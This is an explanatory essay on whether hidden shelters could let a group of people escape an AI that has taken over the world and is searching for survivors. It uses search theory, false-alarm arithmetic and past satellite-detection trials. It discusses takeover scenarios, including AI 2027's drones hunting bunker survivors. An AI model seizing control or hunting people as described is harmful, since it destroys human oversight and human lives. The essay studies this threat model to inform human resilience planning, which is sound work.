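# Could hidden human shelters escape detection by AI-driven surveillance?

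## What would a hidden shelter have to hide from?

A hidden shelter is a place built or adapted for a group of people to live in unseen for years. Governments and private citizens have long built shelters against bombs and fallout. Since the 2000s, a few researchers have also asked whether a better kind of shelter could protect the human species as well as the people inside. They usually call this a "refuge", meaning a well-stocked, always occupied place whose occupants could outlast a worldwide catastrophe and then rebuild. The catastrophe that matters here is an AI takeover, in which AI systems come to control the world and people cannot get that control back.

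A hidden shelter would save few lives for its cost, so its defenders count the generations who might come afterwards. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2014) sets out their case before criticising it. Robin Hanson had argued that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would noticeably improve humanity's chances in a range of disasters. Jason Matheny added that the Americas and Polynesia were each first settled by fewer than 100 founders, and that even if 100 survivors needed thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, this would be a small setback compared with extinction. The case depends entirely on extinction being permanent. People can rebuild institutions, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), doing so cannot reverse biological extinction.

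Plans for AI emergencies can leave out the cases where a hidden shelter would matter. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides cases in which AI systems escape human control into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. For the first group, Gruetzemacher plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. For the second, heosts only preventive measures, with no plan for response or recovery. This is a sensible use of planners' time, but Gruetzemacher also notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction. Some people may therefore survive them, and a hidden shelter is meant for those people.

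### When refuges help

Beckstead reasoned that a refuge is useful only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not. He went through the proposed catastrophes and found that most fail at least one of these conditions.

He called earthquakes and hurricanes "underkill" because they leave so many people alive that humanity could recover without a refuge. Climate change, gamma-ray bursts and supernovae do such lasting damage to the environment that waiting underground solves little. He could think of only two ways a burst of destruction might leave survivors only in a refuge, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt). He doubted both, partly because the world already has refuges of a sort. Switzerland has shelter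 places for its whole population, American nuclear submarines carry crews of over 100 and can stay submerged for more than 90 days, and there are more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples.

Beckstead was somewhat more hopeful about refuges in a famine or social collapse. In a collapse, a refuge might keep skilled people, food and tools together while other survivors were scattered. In a famine, there might be enough food for some people but not for all, and fighting or pressure to share could leave too little for anyone. An isolated, well-stocked refuge might escape that if it were kept secret from hungry neighbours.

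He classed runaway AI as "overkill", along with alien invasion. He wrote that refuges would be of limited use because "such forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors."

That may well be right, but destroying a shelter and finding it are different tasks, and a weapon that can crack any bunker is useless if nobody knows where the bunker is. Beckstead does not argue that a hostile AI would find out. AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of how a takeover might go, does not argue this either. In its darker ending, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones then "mop up" the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, but the scenario does not explain how the drones find them. The question has come up elsewhere, though rarely as the main subject. In a comment on *help us make civilizational refuges happen*, a forum post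 seeking volunteers to plan refuges, one reader wondered in what share of possible futures a bunker would have to be well hidden to be of any use, and gave the example of a world war in which automated weapons seek out targets.

Even perfect hiding would secure only the survival part of Beckstead's bet. Recovery would also require the AI to fail, leave or tolerate people in the open at some point.

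### A threat that searches

Thick walls, filtered air and plenty of stored food protect people from fallout just as well when a bunker's location is public, and secrecy is also unnecessary against many other threats. In *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), the Society for Risk Analysis described a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams of two successful refuges from the first two years of COVID-19, China and Western Australia, neither of which was hidden.

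The Greenbrier bunker shows why a shelter needs secrecy against an enemy that can target it. In the late 1950s the American government began building it under a luxury hotel in West Virginia, so that Congress could keep meeting through a nuclear war. The bunker could keep out fallout but could not withstand a direct hit, so it relied mainly on the Soviet Union not knowing its location. Newspapers exposed it in May 1992. *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that congressional leaders said they had always known that revealing the location would jeopardise the programme's security. The disclosure probably ended the bunker's use as a wartime meeting place, even though the structure itself had not changed.

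An engineer can test a shelter's walls and add a safety margin, but its secrecy has to hold every day, and small risks accumulate. If a shelter had a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each day, independent of other days, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year.

Designers of refuges have considered secrecy, but mostly as a way to hide from other people. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists it among the qualities of a good refuge because it would protect the occupants from other survivors. An AI with satellites would be much harder to hide from. The nuclear submarine, which navies built to escape detection in war, is probably the closest thing to a ready-made refuge from such an AI. *The map of shelters and refuges from global risks*, a forum survey of the options, lists old submarines as possible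 moving refuges, limited mainly by food and repairs.

### How a shelter gives itself away

The example here is an imaginary shelter for 100 people, the number Hanson uses. It is underground in sparsely populated hills and has its own power, water and air. Its builders finish it and its occupants close the door before the takeover. The occupants plan to stay inside for ten years.

The Greenbrier bunker gives a rough idea of the space and food needed. It had about 112,500 square feet of floor for 1,100 beds, according to *Greenbrier Bunker* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). At the same ratio, 100 people need around 10,000 square feet, or 950 square metres. Food is harder to provide, because the Greenbrier's larder could feed 1,000 people for 60 days, which is enough for 100 people for only 600 days. To last ten years, the imaginary shelter must store about six times as much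 food as the Greenbrier did, or grow some of its own, which takes power and equipment.

Each of these needs leaves a signature, a trace that distinguishes the shelter from its surroundings. At the Greenbrier, the most obvious was concrete, 50,000 tons of it according to the Federation of American Scientists. The government announced a new hotel wing, but the builders were not convinced. One recalled that "a fool would have known" it was a bomb shelter, and a contractor who had just installed 110 urinals in a supposed exhibition hall asked the hotel's manager what he planned to exhibit. Some signatures last as long as people live in the shelter. Baum and colleagues point out that an underground refuge will overheat unless it releases its waste heat to the surface or into rock, groundwater or ice.

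To discover a shelter from its signature, a searcher has to achieve detection (noticing that something is there), identification (establishing what it is) and localisation (fixing where it is). If a heat sensor picks up a faintly warm patch on a hillside above the 100 people, the searcher has detected something and made a fair start on localising it. But the warmth might come from a spring, an old mine or rotting vegetation, and the searcher can't identify the source as a shelter until it rules these out.

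The steps can come in another order. Suppose instead that the searcher reads old invoices and notices that a small company with no obvious business once bought ten years of dried food for 100 people. Now it has a good idea of what it is looking for and no idea where. The invoice can still serve as a cue, a clue from one source that tells another sensor where to look. If the company also owned land in the hills, a satellite can concentrate on a few square kilometres instead of a continent, and a warm patch that would mean nothing by itself begins to look suspicious. The Greenbrier's neighbours were in the opposite position to the reader of invoices. They knew exactly where the strange building was, and several of them had guessed its purpose. The public secret lasted some thirty years anyway, apparently because nobody who cared to use those guesses had gathered them up. (That the secret held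 against the American public does not prove that it held against Soviet intelligence.)

So a shelter can reveal quite a lot of information and still survive, as long as no searcher combines it. An AI with access to everyone's records might be unusually good at combining it.

### Three searchers

If an AI in control wanted to find survivors, which is far from certain, the difficulty of hiding from it would depend on its means of searching. Talk of "superintelligence" tends to blur this, so we need to separate three cases.

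A desk searcher works with what already exists: the satellites now in orbit, the radio and telephone traffic that existing receivers pick up, and archives such as old aerial photographs, land registers and customs forms. Unlike a human agency, it can read and compare all of this. The archives include records from before the takeover, so a satellite photograph of the digging could reveal the shelter even if it was taken three years before the 100 people closed the door. But the desk searcher cannot read what no sensor recorded. If cloud covered the hills on the days when the soil lay bare, and no radar imaged them, there is no picture to analyse.

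A field searcher can also make new sensors and cheap drones in great numbers and send them anywhere. In AI 2027, the robot economy produces a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, and both superpowers have swarms of insect-sized drones soon after. A year at that rate would produce twelve million robots, or about one for every twelve square kilometres of the Earth's land if all of them searched, though in the scenario most have other work. When a satellite shows a blurred warm patch on a hill, the searcher can send a machine to land there and listen. It can also tolerate far more false alarms (ordinary places flagged as possible shelters), because checking each one takes little effort.

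An AI that moves earth on a large scale hardly needs to search for a shelter, because its industry would uncover the shelter while reworking the land. In AI 2027, factories and solar panels spread over the prairies and the icecaps, and the AI later reshapes the whole surface of the planet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues more generally that people depend on many physical features of their surroundings, and that a large enough change in any of them would be unsurvivable, even if extinction were not inevitable at first. Camouflage would not protect a shelter from such changes, but building it deep underground or somewhere the AI has no use for might help its occupants survive longer.

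The three kinds of searcher differ in what the AI needs first. Gruetzemacher lists what a global-scale AI system depends on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. A desk searcher needs only the data centres, networks and power, plus existing sensors. The other two kinds also need robots and factories that run without human workers, on a far larger scale than anything that exists today. An AI might therefore be limited to desk searching for years, and hiding might matter most during those years.

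The evidence is uneven in the same way. There is a good deal of it for the desk searcher, because its sensors exist, physics limits what they can detect, and people have tested automated image analysis on real pictures. For the field searcher, the evidence is physics, which limits a drone's thermal camera as much as a satellite's, and the rest is extrapolation. For the earth-moving searcher, there are only arguments and stories. AI 2027 is a carefully worked-out story, but the fact that its drones find the bunkers is not evidence that real ones would. Beckstead's "overkill" looks right for an AI that can dig up the planet and plausible for one with millions of drones. Whether it is right for an AI that has only today's sensors and existing records is an open question.

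### What the historical cases can stand in for

Nobody has hidden a shelter from an AI of any of these kinds. The nearest substitutes are past searches for secret nuclear plants, hunted people and mobile missile launchers, in which determined human searchers looked for something that others badly wanted to keep hidden. These cases are useful because they usually include leaks that a calculation can leave out, such as a contractor who talks.

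These cases make the 100 people's chances look better than they are, for two reasons. First, human searchers have always had too few analysts. An agency can photograph a country much faster than its staff can study the photographs, so a site may have stayed secret because nobody looked at the right picture. Machine reading takes away most of that protection. Second, people in hiding often had outside help. The Greenbrier bunker was under a working hotel, which provided an excuse for deliveries, and a dozen or so government employees posed as television repairmen while they changed its filters and kept its food and medicines up to date. People in a shelter after a takeover might have no one outside to bring them anything, and no ordinary traffic to hide among.

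Having no outside help also has an advantage, because helpers can talk about what they know. When the Los Angeles Times asked how the Greenbrier secret had got out after more than three decades, a congressional source suggested that with the Soviet Union gone "tongues may be loosening." With no deliveries and no staff coming and going, the 100 people would avoid that danger, but anything their builders and suppliers wrote down before the door closed could still expose them.

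## How does a search of the whole planet work?

Search theory is the mathematics of finding things when looking takes effort and any look can fail. It began in the Second World War, when the United States Navy needed to find German submarines. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces it to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the navy's antisubmarine research group, who had worked out many of its basic concepts by spring 1942. The US Coast Guard has used it since the 1950s to look for people lost at sea, and the same formulas apply to a search for 100 people sheltering under a hillside.

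### Covering the ground

Suppose a searcher wanders through an area with no idea where in it the target lies. Koopman's formula gives the chance of success:

P = 1 − exp(−WL/A)

P is the probability that the searcher detects the target if the target is in the area. A is the size of the area and L is the length of the path searched. W is the sweep width, which measures how easily a given sensor detects a given target in given surroundings. The expression exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x.

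*A Method for Determining Effective Sweep Widths for Land Searches* (Robe and Frost, 2002) explains sweep width with two imaginary teams. One team finds everything within 50 feet on either side of its path and nothing farther away. The other finds half of everything within 100 feet on either side. Both teams find the same number of objects per mile, so both have a sweep width of 100 feet.

Measuring sweep width takes an experiment. Robe and Frost sent 32 volunteers along a track through woods in West Virginia, past fluorescent orange gloves and black rubbish bags placed at random distances. The sweep width was about 36 metres for the gloves and 58 metres for the bags. In ideal conditions people noticed a glove from very far away, but on an ordinary walk through the trees the bag's size mattered more than the glove's colour.

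The formula is exponential because parts of a random search path overlap. WL is the area the searcher effectively sweeps, and WL/A, called the coverage, is that area divided by the total area. If we cut the path into many short pieces and scatter them at random, each piece has a small chance of passing the target, and the target stays hidden only if every piece misses. Multiplying the probabilities that each piece misses gives exp(−WL/A), the probability that the target stays hidden.

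In Robe and Frost's worked example, three people search 1.5 square kilometres for a missing person. Each walks 2.5 kilometres with a sweep width of 58 metres. Together they effectively sweep 0.435 square kilometres, a coverage of 0.29, which gives a probability of detection (P) of about 25 per cent. Doubling the team raises P to 44 per cent rather than 50, because some of the new paths cross ground the first three have already covered. A coverage of 1 gives 63 per cent, and a coverage of 3 gives 95 per cent.

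An AI could waste less effort than this by flying its drones along parallel lines. The gain may be modest, though. Robe and Frost note that the formula works well even for straight, evenly spaced tracks when terrain and vegetation are uneven, as they would be in most places where people would hide.

Earth's land area, A, is about 149 million square kilometres. Suppose a drone has a sweep width of 50 metres against a hidden shelter and can search 300 kilometres of track a day (I made up both drone numbers).

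A coverage of 1 then takes about 3 billion kilometres of flying. A thousand drones would need 27 years, and a million would need ten days. Coverage of a given area depends only on WL, the sweep width times the distance flown, so if the builders halve the shelter's sweep width, the searcher can cancel the gain by doubling its fleet. Concealment can defeat a growing fleet only if it reduces the sweep width to nearly zero.

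These figures also assume that the searcher spreads its effort evenly, but a competent searcher would not. Richardson analyses a case, originally Koopman's, in which the target's likely position follows a bell curve around a best guess. The best plan is to search a disc around the guess and gradually widen it, going over the middle repeatedly. The expected time to find the target is proportional to the square of the curve's width, so a cue that shrinks the uncertainty from 100 kilometres to 10 cuts the expected time by a factor of 100. An invoice for dried food and an entry in a land register could therefore help a searcher with 1,000 drones as much as 99,000 more drones would.

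### Looking at the same place again

A desk searcher gets most of its coverage from satellites that keep returning to the same places. If each look has a chance p of revealing the shelter, the chance that at least one of n looks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10 per cent, thirty looks give a 96 per cent chance of discovery, and a year of daily looks makes it practically certain.

Repeated looks would find nearly every shelter only if each look were an independent chance, as the formula assumes. Haze that hides a vent on Monday may well clear by Tuesday, but a rock overhang will hide it on both days. Suppose half of all shelters are invisible to a particular sensor and each look has a 20 per cent chance of revealing any one of the others. The first look still finds 10 per cent of the shelters on average, but thirty or even three hundred looks find only about half of them.

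The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, went wrong in this way. The airliner carried two flight recorders, each with an acoustic beacon. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later calculated how strongly that silence should have counted as evidence that the wreckage was elsewhere. They gave the equipment a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working beacon within range, and each beacon an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or broke independently, ships within range had a 92 per cent chance of detecting at least one. If a crash that broke one always broke the other, the chance was only 72 per cent, because the second beacon added nothing.

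Both of Flight 447's beacons apparently broke, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. The equipment would very likely have detected working beacons, according to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014). Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of looking with different technology. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, pointed out that they would not have found it if they had treated the area as cleared.

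Stone and colleagues also accounted for almost six days in which aircraft and ships found no floating debris. They allowed a 70 per cent chance that this search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. If q is the calculated chance that an effective search misses, the overall chance of a miss is 0.7 + 0.3q. More flights reduce q but cannot bring the overall chance below 70 per cent.

People in a shelter would want the sensor to fail for a lasting reason, with that 0.7 as high as possible. They could not easily check that they had such a reason, and it would protect them only against that sensor. For example, a shelter that doesn't show up in photographs may still give off heat that a thermal sensor can detect.

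### False alarms

Koopman's formula counts every detection as a success, but in a search of the whole planet, most detections would be of something other than a shelter. Richardson still listed such false targets among the unsolved problems of search theory more than forty years after Koopman began his work.

Suppose we divide the Earth's land into 149 million tiles of one square kilometre, and 1,000 of them contain a shelter. A system that reads satellite images flags 90 per cent of the tiles with a shelter and 0.1 per cent of those without one. It finds 900 shelters but raises about 149,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 167 is correct. All the starting figures except the land area are invented for illustration, and real detectors may do much worse.

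The cause is the base rate, the share of tiles that contain a shelter, which is one in 149,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a medical example. A test is 99 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people are so common that their false positives far outnumber the true positives.

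He was writing about software that detects computer break-ins, and he concluded that false alarms limit it much more than missed intrusions do. The same is true of the tiles. If the system caught every shelter instead of 90 per cent of them, it would add 100 correct flags and barely raise the chance that any given flag is correct. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, about 134,000 empty tiles would drop off the list. The list would be almost as long if the planet held one shelter instead of 1,000, so searching for the last group of survivors would take nearly as much work as searching for 1,000 shelters.

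Keeping the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent everywhere would be difficult. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a detector tuned to produce one false detection per frame produced up to three at new locations. A similar increase here would triple the list.

A second test shortens the list of flagged tiles. Suppose a heat sensor checks each one and passes 90 per cent of the real shelters but only 1 per cent of the false alarms. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, 810 shelters and about 1,500 false alarms remain, so more than a third of the remaining flags mark real shelters. The second test also rejects 90 shelters that the first system had found, which may be an acceptable loss. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) uses a related method that combines several weak detectors, each of which raises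 many false alarms, into a stronger one.

But the same thing can fool two tests. An old mine may have heaps of dug-out rock around it and warm air coming from its mouth, so it could look like a shelter to both a camera and a heat sensor. If a tenth of the false alarms are like this, about 16,000 remain after the second test instead of 1,500.

### Going to look

A searcher could skip the second test and send a drone to every flagged tile. If 1,000 drones each make ten visits a day, they can check all of the roughly 150,000 tiles on the original list in 15 days. A hundred human teams, each visiting one tile a day, would need about four years.

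Human organisations therefore have to ration their visits. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025) describes a Wisconsin project to detect manure spreading from satellite images. A state agency screened the detections at a desk and sent specialists to check only those that passed. Another organisation did its own checks, but of the 57 detections sent to both, only five received a follow-up from both. The US Air Force had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) found that its sharpest sensors needed so much human attention that they could monitor only a small area. The researchers wanted software to filter out most false targets before anyone looked closely.

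People also get worse at this kind of work as it goes on. Axelsson expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even real ones. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) suggests that scanning large, monotonous images for rare objects may tire people and lead them to mark things that are not there, but notes that researchers had not yet tested this.

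The main advantage of machine analysis may be that it makes each false alarm easy to check, rather than that it reads pictures quickly. The searcher can then use a much more sensitive detector. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of shelters and 1 per cent of empty tiles. False alarms would rise to about 1.5 million, which would take the hundred human teams 41 years to check. Ten thousand drones could check them in 15 days, and the first pass would have missed only ten of the 1,000 shelters.

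Many false alarms also have lasting causes, such as warm springs. Once a drone has visited one, the searcher can cross it off and spend the next round on whatever has changed.

All of this assumes that a drone can recognise a shelter. If it lands above the 100 people and records an ordinary hillside, the searcher will cross off the one tile it should have kept. The shelter would then be safer than before the visit, for the same reason that the Air France wreck stayed lost in water that ships had already searched.

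### Lasting for years

A searcher can repeat all this indefinitely, so a shelter's chance of staying hidden depends on its yearly discovery risk, the chance that the searcher finds it within the next year if it has not found it already. If that risk is r every year, the chance of staying hidden for t years is (1 − r)^t.

| Yearly discovery risk | One shelter lasts 10 years | One shelter lasts 30 years | At least one of 50 independent shelters lasts 30 years |
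|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 6% |

These risks are invented, because nobody has measured the real one. How long secret nuclear plants and hunted people have stayed hidden is a better guide to what is plausible. But the table does show how much a small difference in yearly risk matters over time. Risks of 2 per cent and 10 per cent a year might feel much the same to people living underground, since most years would pass without incident either way. Over thirty years, though, they are slightly more likely than not to stay hidden at 2 per cent, and almost certain to be found at 10 per cent.

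Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification, because the searcher finds the easy shelters early and those that remain are mostly hard to find. Suppose half of all shelters face a yearly risk of 20 per cent and the other half face none. The average risk in the first year is 10 per cent, but half of the shelters last thirty years, compared with 4 per cent in the table. Better sensors would raise the risk over time, and so would seals and pipes that wear out. A group that had stayed hidden for ten years would have some reason to think its shelter was hard to find, but only if the searcher had been looking properly all that time.

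### Fifty shelters

Building more shelters helps greatly if the searcher has to find each one separately. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, a single shelter has a 4 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, but with fifty independent shelters, the chance that at least one lasts is 88.5 per cent. One surviving group may be enough to prevent extinction. At a yearly risk of 20 per cent, though, even fifty shelters would probably all be gone within thirty years.

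The fifty shelters must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. If one organisation pays for all of them and keeps a ledger of their locations, finding any shelter could lead the searcher to the ledger and then to all the others. Fifty shelters linked this way are no more likely to leave a survivor than a single shelter. In the extreme case where they all survive or fall together, there is a 4 per cent chance that all fifty last thirty years and a 96 per cent chance that none does. The average number of survivors is about two whether the shelters are independent or fully linked, but two or so is a typical result only if they are independent.

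Even a weaker link between the shelters greatly reduces the chance that any of them survive. Suppose the searcher has a 3 per cent chance each year of finding the ledger, and each shelter also has a separate risk of about 7 per cent, so that its total yearly risk is still 10 per cent. The ledger then has a 40 per cent chance of staying hidden for thirty years, and the chance that at least one shelter lasts that long falls from 88.5 to about 40 per cent. Adding another 450 shelters would hardly raise it. A single shelter with no ledger and a yearly risk of 2 per cent would have a better chance of lasting thirty years than the group of 500 would have of keeping even one shelter hidden.

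A shared builder creates the same danger if one worker or one set of old accounts can lead to every site. Using separate ledgers and builders would remove that link, but the shelters might still look alike. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) describes how to turn satellite images into lists of numbers and then search the world for places whose numbers resemble those of a chosen site. *Lens* (2026) searches in a similar way for individual objects within a large mosaic of images, using publicly available models that had not been trained on labelled satellite images. If all fifty shelters had the same arrangement of vents and the same access road, a picture of one could be used to search for the other 49.

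Such searches make mistakes. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026) reports that a search based on a picture of rainforest occasionally returned patches of ocean. But a few false alarms would matter little if the searcher could check them easily. The first shelter it found would also give it its first real example for training its detector.

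## Could satellites see a shelter being built?

A finished shelter may leave little to see from above, but while it is being dug, the site has a heap of broken stone, a vehicle track and bare ground where plants used to grow. Satellites photograph most of the Earth's land often enough to record some of this. A searcher would still have to find the right picture among millions and work out what it shows.

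### The rock from one shelter

The imaginary shelter for 100 people has about 950 square metres of floor. With three-metre ceilings, that is a little under 3,000 cubic metres of space. Water tanks, machinery, ten years of food and a tunnel to the surface also need room, so suppose the builders remove 10,000 cubic metres of rock.

Broken rock takes up more space than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. If it swells by half, the builders would have 15,000 cubic metres of spoil (dug-out rock and soil) to dispose of, or about 1,500 lorry loads of ten cubic metres each. Spread two metres deep, it would cover 7,500 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch.

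These assumptions are rough, but changing them doesn't solve the problem. Builders who dug out only 3,000 cubic metres would still have a spoil heap covering almost a quarter of a hectare. Spreading the spoil one metre deep instead of two would lower the heap but double its area.

An access track may make a larger mark on the land than the spoil heap. A track two kilometres long and five metres wide exposes a hectare of soil. If the dig takes six months and the builders haul the spoil away, about a dozen loaded lorries leave the site each working day.

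### How closely satellites look, and how often

A satellite's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel of its picture covers. A satellite that captures fine detail usually covers only a narrow strip of ground at a time, and its revisit time, the interval between two pictures of the same spot, tends to be longer.

*Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) lists the resolution and usual revisit time of four sources of satellite images. The last two columns of the table below apply those figures to the 0.75-hectare heap and a six-month dig.

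| Source | Width of one pixel | Usual revisit time | Pixels covering the heap | Looks in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m | 15 days | 8 | 12 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5–10 days | 75 | 18–36 |
| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day | 300–830 | about 180 |
| WorldView | 0.3–0.5 m | 1–6 months | 30,000–83,000 | 1–6 |

Eight Landsat pixels are enough to show that a patch of hillside has changed colour, but hardly enough to show what changed it. A Planet image would show the shape of the spoil heap and the track as a thin line, but a lorry would be only about two pixels. WorldView images would show the lorry clearly, but there might be only one from the entire period of digging.

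Cloud reduces all these numbers. If it blocks three out of four pictures, Planet still gets about 45 clear ones and Landsat about three, while WorldView may get none. But the heap stays in place between pictures, so the searcher needs only one clear picture of it. A dig in open country would go unrecorded only if it were very quick or the weather were very bad.

Satellite operators have also been photographing the same places more often. According to *Smartflow* (2025), which describes a system for analysing satellite pictures in bulk, BlackSky can photograph a place up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk. But satellites of this kind generally photograph places that a customer has chosen, so they are more useful to a searcher who already suspects a particular area than to one who has no leads.

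Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which makes images from reflected radio waves, works at night and through cloud. The sharpest commercial radar satellites resolve details smaller than a metre. Analysts can also compare two passes over the same ground to detect that something has disturbed the surface, even where a photograph shows little difference. Rain, ploughing and growing plants disturb it too, so radar is much more useful for seeing through cloud than for reducing false alarms.

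### Letting a machine look

Most published trials of automated search are several years old, and an AI capable of taking over the world would presumably do better. The trials are still useful because some of their failures had more to do with the images and the targets than with the software.

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched satellite images for anti-aircraft missile sites, which usually have four to six launch pads in a ring. They trained a neural network on 94 Chinese examples and ran it over 88,643 square kilometres of southeastern China, which contained 16 sites. The network narrowed this area to 2,079 small patches, which four people with no experience of satellite images checked in an average of 42 minutes. They found 86 per cent of the sites. More experienced analysts who searched by eye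 found 85 per cent, but needed about 57 hours for an equal area.

If all the world's land were like southeastern China, the method would produce about 3.5 million patches, which one person could check in about 30 working weeks, compared with 48 years to search by eye. So even a neural network from 2017 could largely make up for the shortage of analysts that protected secret sites in the past.

But the novices had to reject many patches, because the network raised more than two false alarms per 100 square kilometres, over twenty times the rate assumed in the earlier example of a whole-planet search. They could check each patch in a little over a second because a ring of launch pads is easy to recognise. Nobody could dismiss heaps of rock that quickly, since the heap from a shelter looks much like the heap from a small quarry.

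The trial also missed one site that the network had detected with 99.999 per cent confidence. The program that grouped the network's detections treated any isolated one as a mistake and deleted it, so no reviewer saw the site. A fault like this might hide a shelter for years, without the people inside knowing, until someone changed the rule.

Living where few others do offers a more dependable chance of escaping notice. Marcum and colleagues left out about 5,120 square kilometres, mostly thinly populated countryside, because the pictures available there were too coarse for the network. None of the 16 sites was in that area, but the imaginary shelter would be in that kind of place. A searcher could fill the gap by taking new pictures, but they would come too late if the dig was already over.

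*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, a follow-up from 2020, shows how a searcher could rule out many of the false alarms. It combined the results of separate detectors for the parts of a site, such as empty launch pads and missile vehicles, which cut the error rate by more than 85 per cent while still finding all 16 sites. A searcher looking for shelters could similarly combine signs such as a heap, a new track and lorries that keep returning. Each is ordinary alone and the combination is rarer, but quarries have all three.

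### What a detector learns to find

A detector's accuracy in a test may be a poor guide to its accuracy across a country. Sheng, Irvin and colleagues (2020), in *OGNet*, trained a network to recognise oil refineries from the air. In their test set, three out of four of its flags were correct. They then divided the continental United States into 5.08 million tiles and ran the network on all of them. After they discarded two regions full of false alarms, 1,902 flagged places remained, and only 114 of them, or one in 17, were refineries. Common mistakes included grain elevators and water treatment plants. The share of correct flags probably fell because refineries made up more than 1 per cent of the test set but appear in only a tiny fraction of the country's tiles.

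The network, trained to find refineries, also unexpectedly picked out 336 petroleum terminals, which have similar storage tanks. But it found only 24 per cent of the terminals in public databases, compared with 73 per cent of the refineries. Nearly half of the missing refineries were errors in the databases, which gave the wrong location. A detector can therefore miss many sites similar to those it learned to find, and nothing in these trials closely resembled a shelter.

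Computing time is not much of an obstacle. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a program that searched all of Pennsylvania, 119,000 square kilometres, in two hours on a single graphics processor and found 3,200 fracking wells. At that speed, one processor could cover the Earth's land in about 15 weeks, and a hundred could do it in little more than a day. In a separate test in North Dakota, the program found 90 per cent of the wells, and 85 per cent of its detections were correct. A fracking well, with its cleared ground and access track, resembles a small excavation more than a refinery does, so these results are encouraging for a searcher. But they may not carry over to shelters, because fracking wells are numerous, look alike and provide plenty of training examples.

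Illegal mines may be the best comparison, since searchers do not know where they are and their owners do not want them found. For *Mining and Tailings Dam Detection In Satellite Imagery Using Deep Learning*, Balaniuk, Isupova and Reece (2020) searched 237,000 square kilometres of Brazil using free Sentinel-2 images and free software. They report that their neural network identified every visible mine, and that 263 of the mines it found had no official concession. It also wrongly flagged many river banks and irrigation dams, which they removed by hand.

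However, even the mines counted as small in Brazil were much larger than a shelter. The example they give covers 0.7 square kilometres, more than 90 times the area of the spoil heap. At Sentinel-2's resolution, it fills 7,000 pixels and the spoil heap fills 75. The trial shows that a searcher with almost no budget can find unregistered mines across a region nearly the size of Britain, but not that the same searcher could find a hole as small as the shelter's.

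### Earth moved and nothing built

The Space-Based Machine Automated Recognition Technique (SMART) is the programme that comes closest to looking for a shelter under construction. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, set it up to raise alerts about changes anywhere in the world. Its first test case was heavy construction. The detectors had to use a series of pictures from different satellites to decide when a project began and ended, and to sort each picture into a phase such as site preparation or active construction.

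SMART's construction sites were larger than 8,000 square metres, counting all the ground that the work disturbed. The shelter's spoil heap would cover 7,500 square metres, and the track and entrance area would easily bring the total above 8,000.

Size would not have been enough, though. According to Goldberg and colleagues, SMART's targets were factories, shops, blocks of flats and similar buildings. Its rules excluded roads on their own and land that was cleared but not built on. In the pictures, a shelter would look like a track leading to a patch of cleared land, so a detector that followed SMART's rules perfectly might ignore it.

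A searcher looking for shelters would write different rules. It could look for places where someone opened the ground, brought in vehicles for months and then left without putting up a building. Thinly populated hills may not have many such sites. Some will be abandoned projects, forestry yards, small quarries and buried pipelines, but the list would be far shorter than a list of all bare ground. Most of the sites on it would have an innocent explanation in the records.

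It is uncertain how accurately SMART's detectors could do this. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) describes one team's system, which improved over 18 months on both the regions used for training and regions withheld for testing. Kitware, the software firm behind the system, said in an April 2024 blog post, *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission*, that it had exceeded its targets for detecting construction by the end of the programme's second phase. The post gave no figures, and a contractor's account of its own success deserves some caution.

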